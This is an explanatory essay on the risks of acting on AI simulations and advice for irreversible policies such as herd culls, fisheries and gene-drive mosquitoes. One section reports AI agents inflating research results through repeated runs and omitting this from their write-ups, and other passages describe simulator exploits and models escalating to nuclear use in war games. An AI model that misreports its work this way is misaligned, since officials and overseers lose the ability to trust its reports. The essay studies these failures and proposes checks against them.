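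Rare disasters are another problem, because a good average score is very weak evidence that a forecaster can predict them. Suppose a type of policy has a 1% chance of causing a disaster. A forecaster who correctly says 1% every time will get an average Brier score of 0.0099, and one who always says 0% will get 0.0100. A ranking based on such scores could easily put the second forecaster first.

Counting disasters doesn't help much either. If herd culls had a 5% chance of causing a collapse, agencies would have to carry out about 60 without a collapse before anyone could reject that figure at the usual level of statistical confidence, whereas a weather model can make 60 forecasts in a month. This also assumes that the culls were similar enough to count as repeated trials.

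## What goes wrong when an AI also chooses the policy and argues for it?

An AI system can run thousands of policies through a simulation, pick the one with the best result and write a report recommending it. This creates two problems beyond those of forecasting. The search tends to pick policies that the simulation overrates, and the official who reads the report may never see the failed attempts behind it.

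### The optimiser's curse

Suppose an AI compares 100 policies, each with a true value of 0. The simulation estimates each value with an independent random error that has a standard deviation of 10 points. The estimates are right on average, but the highest one will be about 25 points because it has the largest error in the policy's favor.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this effect its name. It gets worse as the number of policies grows:

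| Policies compared | Average estimate for the winner (true value 0) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 15 |
| 100 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 39 |

An AI with a fast emulator can easily compare 10,000 policies, whereas a team of human analysts might compare three or ten, so the estimated benefit of the policy the AI ranks highest needs a larger discount.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the effect doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Let *V* be a policy's estimated value and *v* its true value. The winner has the highest estimate, and no policy has a higher true value than the one that is really best, so:

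$$V_{\text{winner}}-v_{\text{winner}}\;\ge\;V_{\text{best}}-v_{\text{best}}$$

If the estimates are right on average, the right side averages 0. So the left side, the disappointment with the chosen policy, averages at least 0.

The table shows the worst case, in which all the policies are equally good. If one policy is far better than the rest, it will usually be chosen and its estimate will be about right. The curse is also weaker when the estimates share their errors. In Smith and Winkler's example, several plans for developing an oil field all rely on the same estimate of how much oil is there. A mistake in that estimate affects every plan, so it does less to favour one over another.

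An official has to decide whether to act at all, as well as which plan to choose. If an aerial survey overestimates a herd by 20%, every plan for a cull may look better than leaving the animals alone, and comparing the plans with one another won't reveal the mistake.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the analyst would have expected before running the simulation. In the simplest case, this shrinks the estimate towards the average for policies of that kind:

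$$\text{revised estimate}=m+\frac{s^2}{s^2+e^2}\,(V-m)$$

Here *m* and *s* are the average and standard deviation of the true values of such policies, and *e* is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The larger *e* is, the more the estimate shrinks.

Shrinking estimates toward the average can change which policy ranks highest. Suppose a cautious policy has an estimate of 8 points with a standard error of 3, and a drastic one has an estimate of 20 with a standard error of 15. The drastic policy's error is larger because nobody has data on anything like it. If policies of this kind average 0 points with a standard deviation of 5, the revised estimates are 5.9 for the cautious policy and 2 for the drastic one.

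The weak point is the prior, meaning the values chosen for *m* and *s*. If *s* is 20 instead of 5, the revised estimates are 7.8 and 12.8, and the drastic policy ranks higher again. Ben-Haim asks where an analyst should get the prior, which is hardest to answer for an action without precedent.

He proposes asking instead how large the error could be before a policy's result fell below the least acceptable one. If the least acceptable result is 0, the cautious policy can withstand an error 2.7 times the typical size, and the drastic policy only 1.3 times. If it is 6, the drastic policy can withstand a larger error than the cautious one. This method does not require a prior, but the official has to choose the least acceptable result, and that choice can determine which policy ranks higher.

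### Errors that shrinking doesn't remove

Shrinking works when the errors are random and the analyst knows roughly how large they are. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows what can happen when the model's structure is wrong.

In a version of their example, a policy's benefit rises steadily with its strength, reaches 100 points at 99% strength, then falls to 0 at full strength. An analyst has unlimited, perfectly accurate data from randomly chosen strengths and fits a straight line to them. The line's typical error is only about 6 points, so the model looks excellent. But the line keeps rising, so an optimiser picks full strength, where the line predicts a benefit of 99.5 points but the true benefit is 0.

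If the analyst shrinks this estimate using the typical error, it falls only to about 98, because the model is accurate almost everywhere and the optimiser has picked the one place where it is badly wrong. Fitting a second model to separate data doesn't help either, because it produces the same line.

Bastani and colleagues admit that such a sudden drop is unlikely in practice. They argue that the problem is more likely in policies with many parts, because there are more combinations for which the model could be wrong. To test this, they simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to help them find work. They designed the simulation so that no assignment method could do better than chance. A published algorithm, evaluated by its usual method, still appeared to raise employment by about 60%. Published studies of real refugees had reported gains of 22–75%.

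The real programmes may still work. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism, one of the teams behind those studies produced new estimates with a sounder method, and Bastani and colleagues accept that these establish gains. But the flawed method is common. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported benefits from a data-driven policy, 53 used a model to estimate those benefits, and 35 of them used the same model that had chosen the policy.

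The sounder method uses real outcomes. If officials assign refugees to ten cities at random, about one in ten will go to the city the algorithm recommends for them. Researchers can then count how many of those refugees found work, without modeling what would have happened elsewhere. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) builds on this by designing the search for a policy to account for how researchers will later test it.

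This method works only if somebody has already tried the recommended action, preferably in randomly chosen cases. If no agency has ever cut a herd like this one to 150 animals, there are no outcomes to examine.

### How a search finds faults in a simulator

Reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a reward, is very good at finding faults in simulators. In 2019, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used it to train two teams of simulated players to play hide-and-seek. The hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes and to lock the ramps the seekers could have used to climb in. After many millions of games, the seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it across the floor to the shelter.

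This worked because players moved by applying a force to themselves, and the simulator let them do so even while they stood on a box and held it. A real person can't drag a box across a room while standing on it. The researchers hadn't intended to allow this. The seekers didn't need to understand the rule to benefit from it, because training reinforced whatever won games.

A policy simulation can have similar quirks. Suppose a model of a fishery lets crews find other work the day after the government closes it, because the modeller left out any delay. This hardly matters for small changes in the quota. But an AI searching for the best policy will find that closing the whole fishery does almost no economic harm in the model, and may recommend it for that reason. Such faults are especially likely to make drastic policies look better than they are, because those policies depend on parts of a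 simulation that nobody had reason to check.

One way to catch these faults is to follow the winning policy through the simulation step by step and find out why it won. In the fishery, the policy's average score wouldn't reveal the mistake, but someone who looked at what the crews did in the first month would see it immediately.

### A goal that leaves something out

An AI can recommend a terrible policy even if its simulation is perfect, because the goal may omit something people care about. Suppose a wildlife agency wants to reduce starvation in its herd of 800 animals, and the simulation correctly predicts the following deaths over ten years:

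| Animals left after the cull | Shot | Starved | Total deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| 600 | 200 | 120 | 320 |
| 150 | 650 | 10 | 660 |
| 0 | 800 | 0 | 800 |

If the goal is to minimise starvation, the best policy is to shoot every animal. The agency would notice this and might add a rule that at least 150 animals must survive. The AI would then recommend leaving 150. It could truthfully report that this is the optimal herd size under the agency's rules, but the number would come from the rule, not from any facts about the grass or the animals.

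If the agency counts all deaths equally, the best of these options is a herd of 600. The original goal was mistaken because it included no penalty for shooting an animal. An optimiser will sacrifice any amount of something the goal ignores for a small gain in what it rewards. Here, it would shoot the last 150 animals to prevent ten deaths from starvation.

If an optimiser's objective leaves out something officials care about, a rule against an absurd result doesn't put it in, so the optimiser often goes as far as the rule allows. Officials should be suspicious when a recommendation falls exactly on a limit that someone set by hand. They can also rerun the search with different weights on the things they care about. If the recommended herd size then jumps from 150 to 600, the choice depends on a value judgement that the agency has to make itself.

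### When an AI reports its own results

If the AI also writes the report, the official may not know any of this. The best recent evidence on how AI agents describe their own work comes from AI research, where people can check the experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a better method for training language models. Each agent had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. The researchers compared the results with a recent method that people had invented and the agents had never seen.

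Fable's method didn't improve performance, and Sol's achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. But both agents reported better results. They had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck. In their recorded reasoning, both recognised that this would inflate their scores. Fable described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Fable mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention them at all.

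This is the optimiser's curse again, with repeated runs in place of competing policies. If a method has no effect and an agent reports only the best of 20 runs, the reported result will on average be almost two standard deviations too high. Readers can see that the method does nothing only if they have all 20 results to average.

Both write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were. According to Owen and Bye, the statements weren't directly untrue but left out that the methods were unhelpful, borrowed or both. A later model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which was probably in its training data. It gave no source for the idea.

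The researchers don't know whether the cause was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. This matters little to an official, because the report is misleading either way. This was one research task, and an agent writing about farm policy might behave better. But *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation that Sol sometimes cheats.

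The agents' logs exposed the problem in Epoch AI's test. A government could likewise require an automatic record of every policy and every run, kept by software that the agent can't edit. Checking that record would take time, which would reduce what the government saves by using an AI.

### Why a second AI's agreement proves little

An obvious safeguard is to ask several AI systems and see whether they agree. As with any ensemble of models, this works well only if their errors are independent. If the errors have an average correlation of ρ, averaging the estimates of *n* equally accurate systems is only as good as averaging this many independent ones:

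$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.5, ten systems are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a million would be worth no more than two.

Different language models are likely to make the same mistakes because their developers train them on much of the same text, and sometimes on one another's output. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models in 2025 and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

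If several AIs use the same simulation, they also share its faults. Five language models could all recommend closing the fishery because none of them could tell from the results that the simulated crews found work too quickly. Asking a fisherman about that assumption would be a better check than asking another model.

Disagreement is again more informative, and it's cheap to look for, so officials should still ask more than one AI.

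### Advice in simulated nuclear crises

International crises are an extreme test of AI advice about irreversible action. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most of the language models they tested escalated conflicts between invented countries, in rare cases to nuclear war. Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. Two studies from 2026 tested newer models and got very different results.

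In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. All-out nuclear war was rare, and only Gemini chose it deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

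Deadlines seem to have had a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may explain some of the difference.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models to recommend one of five actions in written crisis scenarios. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in under 2% of its answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8–22%.

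GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so a difference between models can't fully explain the contrast. Part of the contrast arises because each game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model that used nuclear weapons on 2% of turns would use them at least once in roughly 27% of such games. The rest may come from deadlines, opponents responding to each other's escalation, or the game having a winner. The low rate on single questions therefore gives little reassurance about a model that advises a government throughout a crisis.

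Jensen and colleagues also asked each question five times, with the options in random order. The five answers were identical for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers and a non-nuclear action in others. An official who asked only once wouldn't see this variation. But consistent advice isn't necessarily safe. Gemini was the most consistent model in these crises and also recommended nuclear strikes most often.

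The models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, in 31% of answers on average, compared with about 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models shared this pattern, but we can't tell from their agreement whether they learned it from the same news coverage or whether it reflects real differences in how countries plan to use nuclear weapons.

The most useful result for other kinds of policy came from a small check in which the researchers added "None of the above" to the options. In arms control, where the original choice was whether to cooperate, the models rejected both options in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperating under certain conditions. An agency that asks an AI whether to cut a herd to 150 or leave it alone may similarly miss an intermediate answer, such as removing 100 animals and counting again next year.

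The two 2026 studies show that small choices about how to pose the question can change the models' advice, which is a serious problem when that advice may be to start a nuclear war. Neither study tested human experts on the same crises, so they don't show that the models are worse advisers than people.

### Do officials believe AI advice too readily?

The harm bad advice does depends on how people use it. Experiments have found both too much reliance on machine advice and too little, although the usual fear is that officials will defer to it.

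Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, one of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with other evidence that cast doubt on it. They were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. In one of the experiments with members of the public, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether the advice came from the algorithm or the expert. The civil servants didn't show this bias, possibly because a recent scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system had made them more alert to it.

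This is good evidence against special deference to computers, but officials who trust an algorithm as much as a human expert may still trust it too much. The algorithm may be much worse than the expert, or its results may be overstated.

Other experiments found that people can trust algorithms too little. Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes often preferred a human forecaster, even when the algorithm had done better. Jennifer Logg and colleagues found in 2019 that ordinary people gave more weight to advice if they thought it came from an algorithm, but national-security professionals gave algorithmic advice less weight than ordinary people did, and their forecasts were less accurate as a result.

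Explanations can make over-reliance on AI worse. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. But in experiments with mazes, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check.

These results are consistent if explanations help mainly when people can use them to find mistakes. In a maze, you can trace the suggested path to see whether it hits a wall. An official can't check a well-written argument for closing a fishery in the same way. A list of the policies the AI tried, the assumptions the recommended policy depends on and the data behind each assumption would be less pleasant to read, but the official could check it.

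In *WhatIf* (Li, Shirado and colleagues, 2026), five emergency-preparedness professionals questioned a simulated crowd of more than 12,000 agents. They could click on an agent, read why it had run in a certain direction, change an announcement and watch what happened. They used these individual cases to build arguments and found weaknesses in their plans that they hadn't noticed. This is a good way to get ideas, but an agent's convincing reason is hardly evidence that a real person would make the same choice. The study didn't test whether the explanations helped the professionals tell good predictions from bad ones.

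### What did the stadium officials trust?

The emergency-planning study with nearly 13,000 agents, described at the start, is the best record of officials moving from distrust to trust. The staff who doubted the first version because they couldn't check it later committed to using the simulation in future planning.

The staff's confidence in the simulation rose sharply in April 2025, when the researchers showed them the 3,000-student version. They trusted it then because they recognised the place. It had the stadium's layout and the official wording of the evacuation message, but it still lacked the families, and nobody had yet compared it with a recorded ceremony.

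The staff later had better reason to trust the simulation. After the researchers added the families, one official said the simulated exit "mirrored what we experience every time we have it". This match with an ordinary ceremony made the staff willing to use the simulation for bomb threats and severe weather. Li and colleagues call this a "trust bootstrap", because confidence gained in a familiar situation carries over to an unfamiliar one.

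Applying results from an ordinary day to an emergency is reasonable for some parts of the simulation. A narrow aisle is just as narrow in an emergency, so a model's accuracy about bottlenecks on an ordinary day is relevant evidence. But the language model was mainly used to simulate where people would go and what they would tell one another, and fear could change both. The researchers acknowledge that they never observed a crowd under threat.

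The staff still used the emergency simulations to rule out options. One official suggested a temporary gate behind the stage. In the simulation, it was less efficient than the northwest exit, so the team dropped the idea. That may well have been the right decision, but nobody had checked the simulation's predictions for an emergency. Little was at stake, because the staff could return to the idea the following year.

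The staff also questioned what they saw. One noticed that every agent in an early version moved at the same speed and asked about people with disabilities, who might need an exit with a ramp. The staff's knowledge improved the simulation, and seeing the researchers act on it was a legitimate reason for more confidence. But that knowledge could only correct mistakes that somebody recognised from experience.

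Li and colleagues think this kind of trust is most likely to be justified where officials can watch a routine version of the event, change something they control and discuss the results in practical terms. They warn that long-term climate adaptation and national security often have no routine version. A cull to 150 animals has none either, even if a simulation accurately reproduces the movements of a herd of 800.

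## How much more evidence does an irreversible action need?

A wildlife agency that can't test a cull beforehand still has to decide whether to carry it out. How sure it needs to be depends on what it would gain or lose, and on whether it could learn more before the cull begins.

### The break-even probability

Let *p* be the probability that the simulation is right about the cull, *B* the gain from acting if it is right, and *L* the loss from acting if it is wrong. If leaving the herd alone counts as 0, the average value of acting is:

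$$pB-(1-p)L$$

This is above 0 when:

$$p>\frac{L}{B+L}$$

Suppose the agency assigns 100 points to a successful cut from 800 animals to 150, because far fewer animals starve and the herd later recovers. If the survivors are too few to breed well and the herd dies out, the agency loses 300 points. It should act only if *p*, the probability that the cut succeeds, is above 300/400, or 75%. If the loss were nine times the gain, the threshold would be 90%.

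The agency can't take *p* from the simulation's score on past data, because a simulation can match every past count of a large herd and still be wrong about a small one, as the two growth models showed.

### What waiting is worth

If the agency puts the probability at 80%, culling now is worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 300 = 20 points, so it should go ahead if it has to decide today.

Suppose it could instead spend a year on a test that shows for certain whether the simulation is right. More animals would starve in the meantime, so a successful cull would be worth only 90 points. But if the simulation turned out to be wrong, the agency would call off the cull and lose nothing:

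$$0.8\times 90+0.2\times 0=72$$

Waiting is worth more than three times as much as acting at once, even though the simulation is probably right.

Few real tests are this accurate. Suppose a trial detects half of the wrong simulations and never rejects a right one. The simulation still has a 10% chance of being wrong and passing, so the plan is worth 0.8 × 90 − 0.1 × 300 = 42 points. If the trial also rejected a quarter of the right simulations, the plan would be worth only 24 points, barely more than culling now.

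Arrow and Fisher studied this problem in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), for wild land that people could develop now or later but could never restore. They showed that the chance to learn what the land is worth is a reason to preserve it for now, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

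In the herd example, waiting a year and learning nothing would be worth 12 points, so 60 of the 72 points come from the decisive test. Those 60 points are the option value in Arrow and Fisher's sense. Hanemann (1989) showed in *Information and the concept of option value* that option value differs from the value of information in the decision as a whole. An agency that would otherwise cull today gains 52 points from the test, because it loses 8 points by waiting.

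According to the OECD, this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn. If the agency could repair a failed cull at a loss of 40 points, for instance, culling now would be worth 72, the same as waiting for the decisive test. A trial is also worthless if the agency would act the same way whatever the result.

Acting now can be better than waiting for more evidence if delay reduces the benefit. Suppose a year's delay reduced the gain from culling, initially 100 points. Culling now would be better than waiting for the imperfect trial if the gain fell below 62.5 points, and better than waiting for even the decisive test if it fell below 25. In the foot-and-mouth epidemic of 2001, ministers had reason to fear that most of the benefit of a cull would be lost if they waited.

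### When nobody knows the probability

These calculations assume that the agency knows the probability is 80%, but structural uncertainty makes such an exact figure hard to defend. If the probability could be anywhere from 60% to 90%, culling now could be worth anything from −60 to 60 points. This table uses the trial that detects half of the wrong simulations and never rejects a right one.

| Plan | Value at 60% | Value at 90% | Average |
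|---|---|---|---|
| Cull now | −60 | 60 | 0 |
| Run the trial and cull if the simulation passes | −6 | 66 | 30 |
| Leave the herd alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agency that averages the two values chooses the trial. Averaging is simple, but the agency needs a reason to give 60% and 90% equal weight. If its only options were culling now and leaving the herd alone, its choice would depend on small differences in the weights.

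Under a worst-case rule, the agency chooses the plan with the least bad worst result. Here it would leave the herd alone, giving up a possible gain of 66 points to avoid a possible loss of 6. The choice also depends heavily on the lowest plausible probability. If that were 63% instead of 60%, the agency would choose the trial.

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making for problems like this. Analysts run a plan through thousands of possible futures without first agreeing on how likely each one is. They look for what the failures have in common, change the plan to deal with it, and run it again. For the herd, they might find that the cull fails whenever groups of fewer than 200 animals shrink, and then consider a smaller cull.

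Analysts who use this method often compare plans by their regret, which is how far a plan falls short of the best one in a given future. The largest regret is 6 points for the trial, 60 for culling now and 66 for leaving the herd alone, so the trial is the most robust choice. AI makes it easy to run a simulation thousands of times, but analysts will find only the failures that their simulation can produce.

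The philosopher Brian Hill thinks decision makers should also consider how sure they are of the probability itself. His paper *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Decision Making* (2019) describes two urns of black and white balls. Someone has drawn a million balls from one urn, putting each back, and half were black. Nobody has drawn any from the other. You might say there is a 50% chance of drawing black from either urn, but you would have much better evidence for the first. Standard expected-value reasoning gives you no reason to prefer a bet on that urn.

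Hill's rule is that the higher the stakes, the more confidence a belief needs before it can be used in the decision. Suppose the specialists on this herd all put the probability between 78% and 82%, while researchers in the wider field agree only that it is between 60% and 90%. For a cull in one small valley, with gains and losses a hundredth as large, the agency might rely on the specialists' range, and that cull has a positive value even at 78%. For the whole herd, the agency would use the range that everyone accepts, and at 60% the cull loses 60 points.

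The break-even formula gives the same threshold for the valley and the whole herd, because the loss is three times the gain in both cases. Hill's rule allows a different decision for each, which matches how careful people behave when a mistake would be permanent.

Hill disputes the traditional objection that anyone who departs from exact probabilities can be talked into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Hill's answer is that the objection depends on people having a single price at which they would either buy or sell a bet. It seems reasonable for someone who knows only that an urn of 100 balls has at least 10 black and 20 white ones to pay $100,000 for a bet that wins $1 million on black, but refuse to sell the same bet for less than $800,000.

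In practice, it is difficult to choose how much confidence a given stake requires. Hill treats this choice as reflecting how cautious the decision maker is, so two reasonable agencies could choose differently. An agency could also abuse the rule by picking whichever range supports the decision it already wants, unless it must choose before seeing the results.

In the table, the trial is worth more than culling now at every probability from 60% to 90%, so the agency can reject an immediate cull without agreeing on a rule. It still has to decide whether a successful trial would be enough to justify the cull.

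### Who decides how much evidence is enough?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid making value judgements. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought that how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should demand much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

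Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses. They can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same evidence about a vaccine might be strong enough to justify giving it to animals but too weak to justify giving it to children, and the scientist who tested it may not know how it will be used. In the herd example, scientists would report the 80%, and the agency would supply the 100 and the 300.

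This division of labour is attractive because officials are accountable for value judgments and scientists usually aren't. In *Confidence in Beliefs and Rational Policy Making*, Hill (2025) also wants experts to supply beliefs and policymakers to supply values, but he would have the experts report how confident they are in their probabilities. In his example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has high confidence that doubling carbon dioxide would likely lead to 2.5–4°C of eventual warming. It has only medium confidence that the warming would very likely be less than 5°C.

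Rudner had anticipated Jeffrey's reply. To report a probability of 80%, a scientist has to accept that 80% is the right figure, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Heather Douglas strengthened this argument in 2000 by looking at decisions scientists make long before they report a result. In one of her cases, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and their tumour counts differed. Calling borderline slides cancerous makes regulators less likely to miss a danger but more likely to restrict a harmless substance.

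Jeffrey's approach works well once everyone has agreed on a model and on what it should predict. Douglas is right that people make value judgements before that point. The 70% chance that northern cod are "healthy", for example, depends on where somebody set the threshold for healthy. If an AI writes the simulation, it may set such a threshold without officials noticing, and they can't tell from the final percentage which kind of mistake that choice makes more likely.

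### When doing nothing is also irreversible

The precautionary principle is the best-known rule for decisions like these, but people use the name for several different rules. Under the modest version in the 1992 Rio Declaration, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. It allows governments to act on incomplete evidence but doesn't specify how much evidence they need.

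Stronger versions of the precautionary principle put the burden of proof on whoever wants to do something risky, so the agency would have to show that the cull is safe before going ahead. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that such a principle forbids every option when all of them are risky. The cull might wipe out the herd, but leaving 800 animals might let them destroy a pasture that takes a century to grow back, so the agency couldn't show that either option is safe.

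This objection is convincing against a rule based only on the risks of acting. Suppose leaving the herd alone has a 10% chance of ruining the pasture, a loss of 400 points, and the cull would prevent this whether or not the herd recovers. Leaving the herd alone then loses 40 points on average. Compared with that, a successful cull gains 140 points and a failed one loses 260, so the threshold falls from 75% to 65%.

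Sunstein supports some precaution, accepting option value as a reason to pay for keeping choices open when harm may be irreversible. But preventing harm can also have irreversible costs, and the OECD gives the example of money spent on equipment with only one use, such as fishing boats. If a government closes a fishery as a precaution and the boats are scrapped, the money spent on them is lost even if the fish turn out to be fine.

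The philosopher Daniel Steel defends the principle against the charge of paralysis by arguing that people must apply the same version of it to the remedy as to the threat. If a speculative harm is enough to rule out a cull, an equally speculative harm is enough to rule out leaving the herd alone. The standard of evidence is then too low to be useful, and the agency should raise it until it no longer rules out both options. This saves the principle from contradiction, but it leaves the agency comparing the evidence for each danger, much as it would without the principle.

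Malaria is a real case in which acting and waiting both carry serious risks. Some scientists want to release mosquitoes with a gene that spreads itself through wild populations and might be impossible to remove. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* argues that campaigners describe the dangers of this technology vividly but say much less about the dangers of doing nothing. Malaria killed about 610,000 people in 2024, most of them African children. If the technology could prevent even a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 60,000 more deaths. That is a strong reason to test it quickly, but not to skip the tests, because a failed release could also make people refuse a better version later.

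### Is it enough for an AI to beat human judgement?

Supporters of AI advice often say that it needn't be perfect, only better than the human judgement it replaces. There is good evidence that formulas can beat experts. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues reviewed 136 comparisons from medicine and psychology and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average than those of experts. If officials must decide anyway, rejecting the better forecast because it is imperfect makes the result worse.

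But an AI's forecast can be better than a person's and still not be good enough to act on. Suppose that officials who recommend a cull are right 60% of the time and an AI is right 70% of the time. Following the officials loses 60 points on average, and following the AI loses 20, so the agency would do better to leave the herd alone than to follow either.

An AI can also make fewer mistakes than officials and still do more harm, because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose officials make 20 mistakes in 100 decisions, wrongly destroying 5 herds and missing 15 culls that would have worked. If a lost herd counts as 300 points of harm and a missed cull as 100, their mistakes add up to 3,000 points. An AI that makes only 12 mistakes, but wrongly destroys 10 herds and misses 2 good culls, does 3,200 points of harm.

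The comparison should include how officials act on a forecast as well as how accurate it is. Officials who distrust their own forecasts may remove a few animals at a time and watch what happens. If a confident AI forecast leads them to remove the full planned number at once, the agency gets a better forecast but loses the chance to correct a mistake.

Many agencies may also use the same AI, and they would then share its mistakes. If a species survives in ten herds managed by different officials, the officials are very unlikely to destroy all ten herds through separate mistakes. But if they all rely on one AI that is wrong about small herds, it could lead them to destroy every herd. An AI could therefore be somewhat more accurate than the officials about each herd and still be a much greater danger to the species.

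### Acting in small steps

An agency can also learn by acting on a small scale. Ecologists have developed this approach, called adaptive management, since the 1970s. Williams and Brown (2023), in *Four conservation challenges and a synthesis*, describe how it works when nobody knows which model is right. The manager weights several models by how likely each is to be the best, then updates the weights with Bayes' rule after each action, so the models that predicted the result well gain weight.

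Suppose the agency first cuts the herd to 400. The optimistic growth model predicts growth of 72 animals the next year, and the pessimistic one predicts 24. If the agency starts with 80% confidence in the optimistic model and then measures growth of 70, its confidence rises to about 94%, even if each count is typically off by 5%. At 700 animals, the models' predictions are so close that the agency would have learned almost nothing from one year's counts about which model is right. Both models also predict that a herd of 400 will grow, so the agency could stop cutting there if the measured growth was low.

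Williams and Brown distinguish active from passive adaptive management. A passive manager chooses whatever looks best under the current weights and treats anything learned as a by-product. An active manager also considers how much they would learn from each action. If keeping the herd at 700 gives acceptable results every year, a passive manager may keep it there and never find out how smaller herds breed. An active manager might try a smaller herd to find out, accepting a slightly worse year.

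The US Fish and Wildlife Service has managed duck hunting adaptively since 1995. It began with four models of the mallard population and used new counts each year to update how much weight it gave each model. This approach suits hunting rules because the agency gets new data every year and can change the rules before the next season.

Williams and Brown say success stories are still relatively rare. One reason is that a manager with several models has to plan for every combination of herd size and the weight given to each model, which takes far more computing. Another is that the ecosystem may change while the manager is learning about it, so a lesson from wet years may be wrong in a drought.

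The weights can also mislead a manager because they always add up to 100%. If every model is wrong, the manager may become almost certain of the least wrong one. A manager should also check whether the results are surprising under all the models. For instance, if the herd of 400 shrank by 60 animals, neither growth model would be a good guide to what to do next.

### Staged trials of gene-drive mosquitoes

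Adaptive management depends on managers being able to stop after a step goes badly. Gene drives are a hard case because they are designed to keep spreading. An animal normally passes each of its genes to about half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome in the cells that make eggs and sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Scientists hope to use gene drives in malaria mosquitoes, either to make females sterile or to stop the malaria parasite from developing inside the mosquitoes.

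A simple calculation shows how fast this could happen. Suppose the copying always works and the drive doesn't harm its carriers. A mosquito then lacks the drive only if it inherits an unmodified chromosome from both parents. If *w* is the share of chromosomes without the drive, then in each generation:

$$w_{\text{next}}=w^2$$

If 1% of chromosomes carry the drive at first, *w* falls from 0.99 to 0.28 after seven generations and below 0.01 after nine. A real drive would spread more slowly, because copying sometimes fails and mosquitoes have to travel to mate, but a small release could still change a very large population.

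The World Health Organization's *Guidance framework for testing genetically modified mosquitoes*, revised in 2021, recommends four phases of testing. Tests begin in laboratories and cages, then move to small releases in isolated places. Researchers next use larger releases to measure whether fewer people catch malaria, and monitoring continues after a government adopts the mosquitoes. Researchers can stop at each phase with most modified mosquitoes that lack a gene drive. The 2014 edition reports broad agreement that field tests should begin with sterile or otherwise self-limiting males, whose effects people can control by halting releases.

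A small first release of a gene drive may grow into a large one by itself. *Considerations for first field trials of low-threshold gene drive for malaria* (Connolly, Burt and colleagues, 2024) says that drawing a clear line between small releases and later phases is impractical, and that "a spectrum of expanding releases" describes the process better. For the same reason, *Pathway to Deployment of Gene Drive Mosquitoes as a Potential Biocontrol Tool* (James, Collins and colleagues, 2018) treats the safety review at the end of laboratory testing as a major decision point. The irreversible decision comes before anyone has seen the drive work in the wild, so the evidence for it has to come from cage experiments, simulations and experience with other organisms.

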